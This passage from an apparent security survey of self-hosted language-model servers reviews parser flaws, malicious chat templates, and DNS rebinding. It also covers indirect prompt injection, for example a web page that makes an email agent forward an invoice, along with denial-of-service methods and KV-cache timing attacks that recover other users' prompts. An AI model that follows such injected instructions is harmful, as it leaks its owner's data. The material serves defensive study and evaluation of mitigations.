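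Only four of the seven new flaws come from model files as defined. Two of these are in Ollama 0.17.0, which reads a length from the file as an unsigned number and converts it to a signed one. A very large length becomes negative, passes a test that only rejects lengths above a maximum, and crashes the server. Another is in LocalAI, whose parser tries to reserve memory for the number of metadata entries declared in the file, up to about 4.3 billion. Even at 32 bytes each, that many entries would take 137 gigabytes.

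The most dangerous new flaw is also in LocalAI, a program that manages models and exposes them through a web interface. A model's configuration can include a command for starting a tool server, and LocalAI 3.12.1 ran that command without checking it. Someone who imported a stranger's configuration and then chatted with the model could be running the stranger's program. The two new flaws in llama.cpp involve deeply nested output grammars and schemas in requests.

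Nine of the 13 older flaws that Sen and colleagues describe as still unpatched in recent releases are in vLLM 0.8.3, which was an old release when they tested it. vLLM had reached version 0.11 in 2025, and the team tested 0.8.3 alongside a version of Ollama from early 2026. The nine results show that LIMAScan can recognise old bugs, but they don't show that vLLM's developers had ignored those bugs. The 33 tests were also too few to suggest that a program that passed them is safe.

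llama.cpp correctly handled the file that declares billions of entries, because its developers had fixed the same mistake in 2024 by adding a check. This is consistent with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, who failed to crash its file reader in 12 million runs. LocalAI uses a separate parser, written in another language, which lacked that check. In C++, a false length can corrupt memory and may let an attacker run code, whereas in Go, which Ollama's developers use, it normally only stops the program. Sen and colleagues found that most of the fixes were very small, often a single comparison with a maximum.

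oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a message to a public mailing list on 15 May, listed six flaws in llama.cpp's parser for GGUF files and called the first one critical. GGUF files specify an alignment, a number that each tensor's starting position must be a multiple of, and the parser sets no upper limit on it. On 32-bit systems, rounding up to a huge multiple can overflow and send the parser to the wrong place in the file. Most computers that run language models are 64-bit, so the label "critical" applies to few of them.

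Another flaw on the list is in the Python code that people use to convert and inspect GGUF files. The code accepts a tensor with billions of dimensions, while the C++ version allows at most four, so opening a suspicious file to examine it could exhaust the computer's memory. An unnamed sender published the message on the day of discovery, and it contains no reply from the maintainers. The message identifies lines of code worth checking, but it is much weaker evidence than a report that the developers have confirmed.

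### Templates that run code, and templates that only add text

If a server runs a model file's chat template without restricting what it can do, the file's author can use the template to run commands on the server. llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, had this flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) reports that the package took the template from the model file and ran it in Jinja without a sandbox. Jinja templates can look up the properties of Python objects, and by following those from one object to the next, a template could reach functions that start other programs.

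The person who reported the flaw edited the template in an ordinary small model from the Qwen family. The model still loaded, and the owner's first chat with it ran a command that created an empty file. An attacker could have run any command that the owner could. The flaw (CVE-2024-34359) has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. The developers fixed it in version 0.2.72 by running templates in a sandbox. OSV published its entry in June 2026, but the flaw dates from 2024.

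LIMAScan's results suggest that not every project has applied this lesson. LocalAI 3.12.1 used a template library with a function for reading environment variables, so a hostile template could copy the owner's API keys into the model's reply. Only the owner would see the keys unless the attacker also had a way to read the reply, for example through an agent that publishes its answers.

Sandboxing prevents a template from running commands, but the template can still add text to the prompt, since that is its purpose. The NemoClaw attacker needed DNS rebinding to change a template already on the victim's computer, but someone who publishes a model could put the same hidden instruction in its template before anyone downloads it. No update would stop this, since the server would be working as designed. The best defences are to get models from their original publisher and to compare the template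 in a converted copy with the original.

### Documents that an assistant passes on

An assistant that summarises a web page copies the page's text into a prompt and sends it to the server. The request comes from the owner's program, over the loopback address, with the correct Host header and any API key the server requires. It therefore passes every check on the connection, even though a stranger wrote part of it. Sen and colleagues distinguish this attack, indirect prompt injection, from attacks at loading time because the hostile text comes in through a document or a tool, and the model and the server may both be sound.

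The attack works because the owner's instruction and the page reach the model as one text, and the server cannot force the model to treat the page purely as information. If the page contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

The page's author has much less control over the server than someone who has completed a rebinding attack:

| Route | What the owner does | What the outsider controls | Main defences |
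|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with DNS rebinding | Visits a page | Requests to every endpoint, and their replies | Host check, login, browser restrictions |
| Model file | Loads the file | Sizes and positions in the file, the template and the weights | Updated software, a sandbox, a known publisher |
| Forwarded text | Asks an application to read it | Part of one prompt | Limits on the application's tools |

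Forwarded text can harm the server mainly through flaws that an ordinary request can trigger, such as the crashes in tool-call parsers. The page's author can also try to make the model write an answer long enough to occupy the GPU for several minutes, but cannot choose an endpoint, change the settings or see the answer.

An attack can do far more harm through the model's tools, and it does not require a flaw in the server. Suppose an assistant can read the owner's email and send messages, and a page it reads contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice. The model writes the corresponding tool call, and the assistant carries it out. The server has worked correctly by generating text, so updating it would not help, and the same page could work just as well on an assistant that used a model in the cloud. The owner has to limit the damage in the assistant, by removing tools it does not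 need and requiring confirmation before it sends or deletes anything.

Running the agent in a sandbox gives only partial protection. In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) examined NemoClaw and OpenShell and concluded that confining an agent to a container does not neutralise attacks of this kind. Itach and Luz make the same argument about a poisoned template, because the sandbox protects the developer's computer but the agent also has permission to use code repositories, company services and cloud accounts.

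The two kinds of harm can combine when a tool can reach the server itself. An agent that can run commands on the same computer as an unprotected Ollama server can also use its management endpoints. Instructions in a hostile page could then lead the agent to rewrite the model's template, so that one page affects every later conversation. NVIDIA's current design makes this harder because the agent never connects to the model server directly. OpenShell forwards the agent's requests and adds the access token without exposing it to the agent. The two harms can also combine when an assistant opens pages in a headless browser. The browser runs the page's scripts, so the page may be able to attempt DNS rebinding even if the owner never visits it.

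### How often this happens to real users

The demonstrations don't measure how often attackers use these routes, because the researchers set up the vulnerable server, wrote the hostile page or file and opened it themselves. The Hacker News knew of no real attacks through the NemoClaw flaw when it became public on 25 August 2026. The flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and OpenCVE gives it less than a 1% chance of being exploited within 30 days.

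The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because hardly anyone could see one. A honeypot waits for connections from the internet, so it would miss attacks that depend on the victim browsing the web or downloading a model. On a victim's computer, a rebinding attack looks like a request from the local browser, and most owners have no reason to keep or read request logs. A poisoned template may have no visible effect until the model gives one bad answer, which the owner could mistake for an ordinary error.

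van Ieperen's crawl covered popular websites, where attackers would have to compromise the site or buy advertising. The thesis suggests searching collections of known phishing sites instead. Even there, a crawler would see an attack on Ollama only if the page did not first check that Ollama was running.

The number of victims also depends on who visits the page. If N people open it, a share s of them run a server with the weakness, and a share b of those use a browser that lets the request through, the attacker reaches about N × s × b servers. With a million random visitors, one vulnerable server per 10,000 people and a permissive browser in half of those cases, the attacker reaches 50 servers. A page that attracts 5,000 people who run local agents reaches the same number if 2% of them have the weak configuration and half of those use a permissive browser. These shares are invented because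 nobody has published measurements of them, but an attacker would probably do better to post a link in a forum for users of local models than to buy advertisements for the general public.

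## Experiments on overloading a server with valid requests

An attacker who can send prompts may be able to overload a model server without exploiting a bug, because a one-sentence prompt can make the operator's hardware generate a long answer. An update can fix a flaw such as the one that let small image files exhaust vLLM's memory (CVE-2026-116177), but no update can eliminate the computation that long answers require.

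The attacker may want to stop the service, slow it down for other users, or run up the owner's bill. An attack that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the others.

### How few requests fill a graphics card

The KV cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The earlier example model has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, so each token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) of memory. A request of 131,072 tokens, a length that many open models accept, therefore needs 16 GiB.

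The experiments in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* used NVIDIA's L40S card, which has 48 GB of memory, and let vLLM use 90% of it. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 GB, which leaves about 27 GB for the cache:

| Tokens in each request | Cache per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | About 200 |
| 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 6 |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 1 |

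Answers fill the cache as prompts do, so a 20-token prompt that produces a 32,000-token answer ends up using about as much memory as a 32,000-token prompt. At the study's assumed price of $0.50 per million input tokens, the longest prompt in the table would cost a paying customer about seven cents, but it is free to send to a server without a login.

### Prompts that lengthen the answer

This line of research began in 2021 with "sponge examples", inputs that Shumailov and colleagues designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that they increased the resources language models used by a factor of about 30 when they had full access to the model. Without such access, they used a single input to increase a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

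A chat model writes until it produces a token that ends the answer, and later attacks try to delay that token. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this using only the length of each answer as feedback. Its program generates 20-token prompts, sends them to the model, and varies those that drew the longest answers. For four of the eight models tested, the search used only about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that forced an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. For DeepSeek R1, that search cost about two cents.

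The team then attacked its own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards. It sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow, and let each answer run to as many as 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. After 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

Limiting the length of answers helped only when the limit was very strict. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed down almost as much as with no limit, and even a limit of 256 tokens left it much slower. A limit of 128 tokens worked, but that is only about a paragraph of English, which is too short for most uses.

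Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a larger server with eight Ascend processors and a 70-billion-parameter model. The first stopped answers that kept repeating the same four-token sequences. The server still collapsed after several dozen hostile prompts, and checking every answer slowed generation for everyone. The second let each request generate up to 1,024 tokens before it had to rejoin the queue. This kept the service running, but people who needed long answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems, had to wait through repeated interruptions. An attacker with several accounts could still crowd the queue.

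Experiments on vLLM seem to contradict these results. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* reports that when 50 to 75% of requests came from a strong answer-lengthening attack, other users waited only 3 to 6% longer for their first token. vLLM rebuilds its batch before every pass through the model, so a long answer occupies one place in the batch while short requests come and go in the others.

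The difference is probably due to the servers. Li and colleagues ran their smaller server on Transformers, a general library for running models, and on cards with little memory. Their larger server handled requests strictly in order of arrival. Their results are therefore most relevant to small private servers that people assemble from general tools. The results also show why answer length is a poor measure of harm to other users. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, scores prompts by how much excess text they produce and how often the model stalls. These scores don't measure whether other users had to wait.

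### Filling the memory that other users need

vLLM's batching protects other users only while there is free memory. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first in line needs more cache than is free, everyone behind it waits, including people with short questions. The attack in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, called Fill and Squeeze, exploits this in two stages:

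1. The attacker fills the cache with prompts that draw long answers.
2. The attacker then sends small requests that push the server just past its limit. Each time, vLLM evicts a running request, and restoring it later takes far more work than the small request did.

The attacker estimates how full the cache is by timing tokens, which arrive more slowly as the cache fills because each pass through the model reads the whole cache. When the estimate shows that the cache is full, the attacker pauses, because vLLM might otherwise evict the attacker's own requests.

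The team tested the attack on vLLM 0.11.2 with three models. The table gives ordinary users' average wait for their first token, in seconds. ExtendAttack is an existing method of lengthening answers, and the team sent its requests either at fixed intervals or with Fill and Squeeze's timing.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack, fixed intervals | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
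|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

For the first two models, timing made the attack much more effective. For the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack prompts sent at fixed intervals did more harm than well-timed plain prompts. Long answers can therefore delay other vLLM users badly if there are enough of them to fill the memory. Each Fill and Squeeze run cost the attacker between $0.42 and $0.95 at the study's prices.

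Spreading the model over four cards instead of two reduced the delays considerably. With eight cards, the attacker could no longer fill the memory, but few private owners would buy six extra cards to prevent this attack.

The team discusses the other defences but does not measure them. A memory quota for each real customer would weaken the attack, but the server would have to refuse any document that exceeded the quota, even when it was otherwise idle. On the L40S above, a quota of a quarter of the cache would hold about 52,000 tokens. The scheduler could also let small requests overtake a large one that does not fit, but people with long documents might then wait indefinitely.

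The study's figures also suggest that timeouts would work badly. If the clock started when a request arrived, a 60-second limit would cancel many ordinary requests to the Gemma model, whose users waited 98 seconds on average before receiving anything. If the clock started when generation began, the same limit would cut off honest users' answers after far fewer tokens during an attack. Qwen3-8B normally writes about 1,700 tokens in a minute, but during the attack it wrote only about 300 per user.

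Limiting each customer to one request at a time isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues found a kind of valid request that let a single client, sending one at a time, slow service almost to a stop for all other users of a vLLM server.

An attacker can also slow other users' requests by displacing their text from the prefix cache. When space runs out, vLLM removes the least recently used blocks, regardless of who filled the cache. A customer who keeps sending new long prompts can therefore push out text that others reuse, and the server has to process that text again. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) measured this on vLLM with a cache of 4,096 blocks and found that the victim's cache hit ratio was only 4.92% during the attack.

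Their defence, PrefixShield, gives each customer a balance that refills at a steady rate ρ up to a maximum β. If a request arrives after time t and creates n new blocks, the balance becomes

new balance = min(β, old balance + ρt) − n.

Under PrefixShield, customers with a negative balance can still use the cache, but when space runs out, the server removes their blocks first. This raised the victim's hit ratio to 84.87%. In another set of runs, the improvement was only about nine percentage points, so the benefit depends heavily on the workload. Unlike a fixed quota, PrefixShield lets one customer use nearly the whole cache while the others are idle. It does not protect against someone who can open any number of accounts, since no new account starts with a negative balance.

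### Exploiting the rules for sharing a server

A server can reduce the average wait by first serving the requests that will get short answers, but it has to predict which ones those are. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) attacked TRAIL, a research scheduler that makes this prediction from the model's internal state. They added 20 tokens to a request, chosen so that TRAIL would expect a much shorter answer than the model went on to write. To choose the tokens, an attacker needs full access to the model and the predictor, or to similar ones. Tokens chosen for a Llama model also reduced the predicted lengths for a Mistral model by 59% on average, but tokens chosen for the Mistral model reduced those for the Llama model by only 25%.

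The team ran TRAIL in vLLM with Llama-3-8B on an NVIDIA B200 card, mixing five manipulated requests with 20 ordinary ones. The manipulated requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average, partly because their answers were shorter. The attack also made the answers worse, and the share of cases in which a judging model rated Llama's answer above a reference answer fell from 84% to 23%. Few customers would accept such a drop in quality to cut their waiting time by up to a third.

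Dai and colleagues also tested two defences on a server with room for 16 requests at once. When they rounded length predictions up to multiples of 128 tokens, the attacker's speed-up fell from 1.42 to 1.25. When they treated every prediction below 120 tokens as 120, it fell from 1.43 to 1.20, but the share of ordinary requests that the attack delayed rose from 37% to 59%. Servers that handle requests in order of arrival, as vLLM does by default, have no length prediction to manipulate.

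Quotas can also create a vulnerability. Some organisations put a gateway, such as the popular LiteLLM, in front of several model servers to give users a single address and each user a separate limit. If a server responds that it has received too many requests, LiteLLM stops sending it requests from any user for a while, five seconds by default. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary user of LiteLLM 1.99.0 could use this rule to cut off other users.

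In one test, each user could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main servers together accepted only 12. The attacker sent 14, within the per-user limit, and LiteLLM then sent another user's requests to a server labelled as in the EU instead of the US. This could be worse than a delay for a company that has promised to keep data in one country. In another test, with a real model on vLLM and a 15-second pause, LiteLLM was still rejecting the victim's requests nine seconds after the attacker had stopped, even though the server answered direct requests normally.

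LiteLLM's usage limits made a second attack possible. After using up their own quota, the attacker sent requests that named the servers the victim relied on. LiteLLM rejected these requests without forwarding them, but counted each rejection as a failure of the named server. Two rejections were enough to move the victim to a backup server. The attacker needs to know the servers' internal identifiers, which LiteLLM's replies can reveal.

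Gao and colleagues prevented the second attack by ignoring such rejections. They prevented the first by keeping a separate record of pauses for each user. The number of victim requests that LiteLLM diverted after the servers had recovered fell from 54 out of 60 to none. The drawback is that when a shared limit really is exhausted, each user has to discover this separately, so more requests go to a server that cannot accept them.

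### Running up a bill

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are often several times as long as the answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. Waiting for the target model to finish each puzzle would have made training slower as the puzzles improved, so the team estimated the length of the reasoning from an open model's internal state.

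Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the puzzles produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. A filter that checked both prompts and answers caught only 1.6% of them. In a simulation with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time. If a share m of requests is hostile and each takes r times as long as an ordinary one, the hostile share of computing time is

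m × r / (m × r + 1 − m).

The simulated result corresponds to an r of about 16. If r were 6.5, in line with the average increase in tokens, the share would be about 42%. Liu and colleagues argue that providers that charge flat monthly fees are the most exposed, because the attacker pays the same however much the model writes.

An attacker doesn't need an account if the victim's application reads web pages. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid tedious but harmless problems in text that an application would pass to a model. The model solved the hidden problem, then answered the user's question correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. On simple factual questions, OpenAI's o1 used 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual, and DeepSeek-R1, which people can run themselves, used 20 times as many. On longer reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1 used at most about twice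 as many.

The attack also worked on coding agents. An instruction file with a hidden problem made OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, use 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, compared with 2.8 times for Claude Code. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source filters, and none detected the hidden problems. Having another model paraphrase the page first removed most of the extra reasoning, but only 40 or 50% of answers were then correct, compared with 60% without an attack. They also suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, so that text on the page cannot raise it. This would limit the computation used for each request, but could leave too little reasoning for a short question about a difficult document.

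### Who would want to overload a private server

Someone who stops a paid service could demand money to end the attack, or might work for a competitor. A competitor could also benefit from slowing the service down, but a customer who only wants faster answers would not, because the queue gets longer for everyone. On a shared internal server, an employee with a grudge could stop or slow the service, but a colleague's faulty script could do the same by accident, so quotas are worth having there even if nobody is hostile. Running up the operator's bill brings the attacker no money, so the likely motive is spite or a wish to make a rival's product unprofitable.

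A local-only server offers almost none of this, since it has no other users and its owner can restart it. The extra electricity also costs little. Suppose a web page adds 7,000 tokens of reasoning to one question. A home computer that draws 350 watts and generates 50 tokens a second would need 140 seconds and about 0.014 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent in most places. The same tokens from GPT-5.5 Pro would cost $1.89 at the $270 per million that Kumar and colleagues quote. An owner whose application also sends requests to a paid model therefore has more reason to limit spending on that model than to protect the local server from overload.

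On an exposed private server, a stranger who wants free computing power needs the server to keep working. But heavy use can still leave the owner waiting behind other people's requests, as the memory figures for the L40S show. Per-user quotas cannot solve this on a server without a login, because it cannot distinguish the owner's requests from anyone else's.

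## Experiments on taking other users' text or the model itself

An attacker can harm anyone using a server by overloading it, but gains from spying only if another user has sent something worth reading. The attackers in these experiments are therefore accepted users of the same server, or people who already run code on the same hardware. On a local-only server, they would have no other user to spy on. An exposed private server without a login accepts any stranger as a user, so a stranger could try to spy on the owner.

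### How response times reveal text

A prefix cache speeds up requests that begin with recently processed text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that one user's text can speed up another user's request because servers compute the cache's fingerprints from the text alone, without including who sent it. An attacker can therefore test a guess at another user's text by requesting a one-token answer and timing the response.

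The cache lets an attacker confirm a prompt piece by piece, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once would be infeasible. If a prompt has n pieces and each has c plausible candidates, the attacker needs at most c × n guesses instead of cⁿ. With 100 pieces and ten candidates for each, the maximum is 1,000 guesses instead of 10¹⁰⁰.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tried this on SGLang, which matches text against its cache token by token. They timed cache hits and misses, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right 99% of the time for a single token. The attack recovered system prompts with an average accuracy of 89.0%, using about 111 queries per token, or about 22,000 for a 200-token prompt. For local servers, they assumed a stable connection, which is more realistic in an office than over the internet. They count a company's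 shared in-house model among the possible targets.

vLLM is harder to attack this way because it caches only full blocks of 16 tokens. The wait does not change until all 16 are right, and with ten candidates per token there are 10¹⁶ combinations. But if the attacker knows the whole block except for one name, a list of common names may be enough. Song and colleagues note that InputSnatch, another timing attack, could extract blocks from vLLM only where the attacker knew the template. Forms and standard letters are therefore at greater risk than free text.

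*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many prompts contain details that an attacker could guess. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, an automatic detector found personal information in 24.3% of prompts. A small language model then guessed the hidden details in 22.8% of those, or about 5.5% of all prompts. An attacker would still have to read the timing correctly to confirm a guess.

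Another attack, PromptPeek, uses the order of the answers instead of the time they take. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, ran it on a version of SGLang that gave priority to the waiting request with the longest cached match. The attacker sends a group of filler requests, several guesses and then more filler. Wrong guesses come back last, while a correct one overtakes the second group of filler. The team ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on one A100 card and simulated the other users:

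| What the attacker knew | What the attacker recovered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's template | The user's own input, in full or in part | 99% |
| The user's input | The template | 98% |
| Neither | The prompt | 95% |

An attacker who knew the template could recover a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. But *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that SGLang 0.5.16 handles requests in order of arrival by default. PromptPeek now works only if the operator has chosen the older scheduling rule.

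All these attacks also require the text to stay in the cache while the attacker guesses. A system prompt sent with every request usually stays there, but a private message sent once disappears when the server runs short of space, and the attacker's own guesses help fill the cache.

### Reading the cache of a busy server

Pennas and colleagues measured when the difference in waiting time is large enough to notice. The difference grew with the length of the cached text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster cards. On a busy server it was no longer noticeable, because queuing time varied far more than the time saved by the cache. This suggested that heavy use protects people's prompts.

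Sun and Xiao found a way around this: the attacker times their other requests, queued behind the guess, instead of the guess itself. Servers work in steps, and each step has a token limit, 2,048 by default for vLLM on an L40S card. If the guess is in the cache, the server skips the work of processing it, and every request queued behind it moves forward.

On an idle server, suppose the budget is B tokens and the guess is h tokens long, followed by u new tokens. The attacker makes the next listener B − u tokens long. If the guess is cached, the server has to process u + (B − u) = B tokens, which exactly fill one step. If it is not cached, the total is B + h tokens, and the listener has to wait for another step. That step takes about 150 milliseconds, even if the guess is only 16 tokens long. On a busy server, the attacker sends more listeners before and after the guess and counts the steps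 in which they finish. The count does not depend on how long the requests queued.

Sun and Xiao measure success by "advantage", the share of cached texts that the attacker recognises minus the share of uncached texts wrongly reported as cached. Perfect knowledge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. On an idle vLLM server running Llama 3.1 8B, four requests gave an advantage of at least 0.985. They then replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service at up to half of the server's capacity. With 20 to 176 requests, the attack still scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Timing the guessed text itself scored no more than 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of capacity, which agrees with Pennas and colleagues' findings. At three-quarters of capacity, the new attack became less reliable, mainly because the server had already removed the victim's text from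 its cache.

This attack only tells the attacker whether the server has recently processed a text that the attacker already has. It does not reconstruct unknown prompts. Even rare false alarms matter if the attacker tries many texts. If a share p of the candidates is really in the cache, f is the false-alarm rate and the attacker recognises nearly every cached text, the chance that a positive result is correct is

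p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

The researchers saw one false alarm in 782 tests and calculated with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate, f, is below 0.61%. At that limit, a positive result is right 62% of the time when one candidate in 100 is cached, but only 14% of the time when one in 1,000 is. The attack is therefore better suited to checking whether a colleague has uploaded a particular contract than to searching through thousands of texts. When the traffic passed through an encrypted reverse proxy, the false-alarm rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%.

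In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions through LlamaIndex, a tool that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to pick which of four passages the tool had ranked first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% on a server at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. On a company's server, an attacker could use the same method to learn which internal document a colleague's question was about. Sun and Xiao used only their own servers, and nobody has shown this on a live service.

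### Separate caches and what they cost

An operator can close this channel by giving each user a separate salt, so that their cache fingerprints never match. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM added this option after a published flaw (CVE-2025-46570) drew attention to the timing leak, but users still share a cache unless the operator turns the option on. Among commercial services, OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation, and Anthropic keeps one for each workspace within an organisation.

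Giving each user a separate cache adds little waiting time on a small server. Sun and Xiao found that, on the L40S card, reusing 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds and reusing 4,096 saves about 300. Users lose this saving only for text that somebody else sent first, so their own conversations still benefit from the cache.

Memory can be a bigger problem, because each user needs a separate copy of any text they have in common. Suppose 50 people use an assistant with a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, on a model that needs 128 KiB of cache per token. One shared copy takes 0.26 GB, while 50 copies take 13 GB, about half of what the L40S has left after loading an 8-billion-weight model. The server can discard idle copies, but it then has to process the system prompt again.

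Pennas and colleagues measured the effect of giving each user a separate cache in vLLM, with ten users who together sent ten requests a second. Separate caches did not reduce reuse when the users had no text in common, but the hit rate fell to zero when users repeated each other's prompts and never their own. Across their tests, a system that allowed some sharing achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separate caches.

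CacheSolidarity marks a cached prefix as suspicious once a second user has reused it, then stops other users from matching text beyond that point. It doesn't block the first reuse, so an attacker whose first guess is right can still learn that it matched. Sun and Xiao detected that first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. They could also tell which prefixes were marked, because a mark changes how much of a later guess the server takes from the cache. Pennas and colleagues themselves say that only full separation is reliable if users need complete protection.

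*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes SafeKV, a system that shares only text that a detector classifies as harmless. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, reports that SafeKV stops more than 94% of timing attacks on average and can handle up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with separate caches. The survey also reports that nobody has tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Pennas and colleagues built a version of SafeKV from the published description, and its detector missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals an illness without naming it.

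Random delays long enough to protect the cache would make the server much slower. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes random variation of about 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao could still read the cache almost perfectly despite this. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text and the design of the attack. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that blurs the timing only after it detects many different guesses branching from the same prefix. This might stop someone who reconstructs a prompt piece by piece, but an attacker who asks about one complete text may never trigger it.

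Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to all such compromises. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, the defence limits an attacker's advantage to ε, and a user's benefit can vary over a range R. The user's average gain from sharing that text is then at most

R × k × ε.

If requests time out after one second, one other account has sent the text, and ε is 0.01, sharing can save the user at most 10 milliseconds on average. With no leakage, sharing saves the operator computation but doesn't benefit users.

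Salts protect users from each other only if users who should be kept apart have different salts. *CacheProbe* (2026) found that most commercial providers now separate caches by account or organisation, but that the gateway OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to many providers, undid this protection. The same can happen on a private server if an application sends everybody's requests with one API key and no individual salts. A private server's gateway should set each user's salt, because a user who could choose a colleague's salt would share that colleague's cache.

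Some operators add a separate cache that reuses whole answers when two questions have a similar meaning. Song and colleagues tested one such program, GPTCache, and could tell with 81.4% accuracy from one attempt, and 95.4% from five, whether another user had asked a similar question. vLLM's salts do not protect this cache, so operators need to separate it by user too.

### When a server mixes up two requests

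Timing attacks work even if the server has no bugs. A memory management bug can be worse, because the server may use one user's stored text to compute another user's answer.

The server keeps a list of which cache blocks belong to which request. When a request ends or its sender cancels it, the server gives its blocks to another request. If the server updates the list too late, the new request may read keys and values that the model computed for the old one. Checking the format of each request would not catch this fault, because each request can be valid and the fault appears only when they overlap in a particular way.

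Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF, a fuzzer (a program that generates large numbers of test inputs), to look for such faults. Each input is a timed script for several clients. For example, the clients might send one request, send another a few milliseconds later and then cancel the first. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes steps and combines parts of different scripts. It keeps the scripts that cause unusual delays or cache activity and modifies them further.

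A changed answer does not always mean that there is a bug, because small rounding differences can tip the model towards another word. GRIEF therefore replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It compares the log-probabilities L that the model gives the two tokens in the replay:

difference = L(new token) − L(original token).

If the difference is tiny and the original token is still among the most likely, GRIEF dismisses the case. A large difference suggests that the server did something wrong.

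The team ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small Qwen model. It found 15 potential flaws. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. The published breakdown covers only 13: seven that corrupted stored state (all confirmed), four that slowed the server and two that crashed it. One crash affected SGLang when it served several LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that fine-tune a shared model. A certain mix of valid requests stopped a newly started server in about ten seconds.

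To see how corrupted state affects users, the researchers gave a larger Qwen model some school maths problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request and ten times beside one that triggered the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but beside the triggering request it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a user would have had little reason to doubt it.

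The known harm from this attack is silent errors in other users' answers. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues does not show that one user's text leaked to another. They describe one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request, but their follow-up test points to a different explanation. When they replaced the attacker's prompt with unrelated text, the victim's wrong answer did not change, as it should have if the attacker's words had reached it. They conclude that the attacker disturbs the server's state without controlling the result. The errors could still matter more than a leak if a company uses the answers for accounts or medical notes.

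### Tracking each user's data on the graphics card

An attacker who controls the list of cache blocks can leak one user's text to another. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used an old vLLM flaw (CVE-2025-24357) to run their own code in the server. They replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same moment, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

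An attacker who can run code in the server can usually also read prompts from its main memory, so the demonstrated attack gives them little new. It still matters for designing defences, because a system that encrypts prompts in main memory would leak them if the attacker could make the graphics card use another user's data.

GIFT is a defence against both kinds of theft. It treats vLLM as untrusted, but trusts the operating system and the software that separates virtual machines. Timing attacks and denial of service are outside its scope. It works as follows:

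1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with that user's key.
2. vLLM schedules and batches the encrypted tokens without being able to read them.
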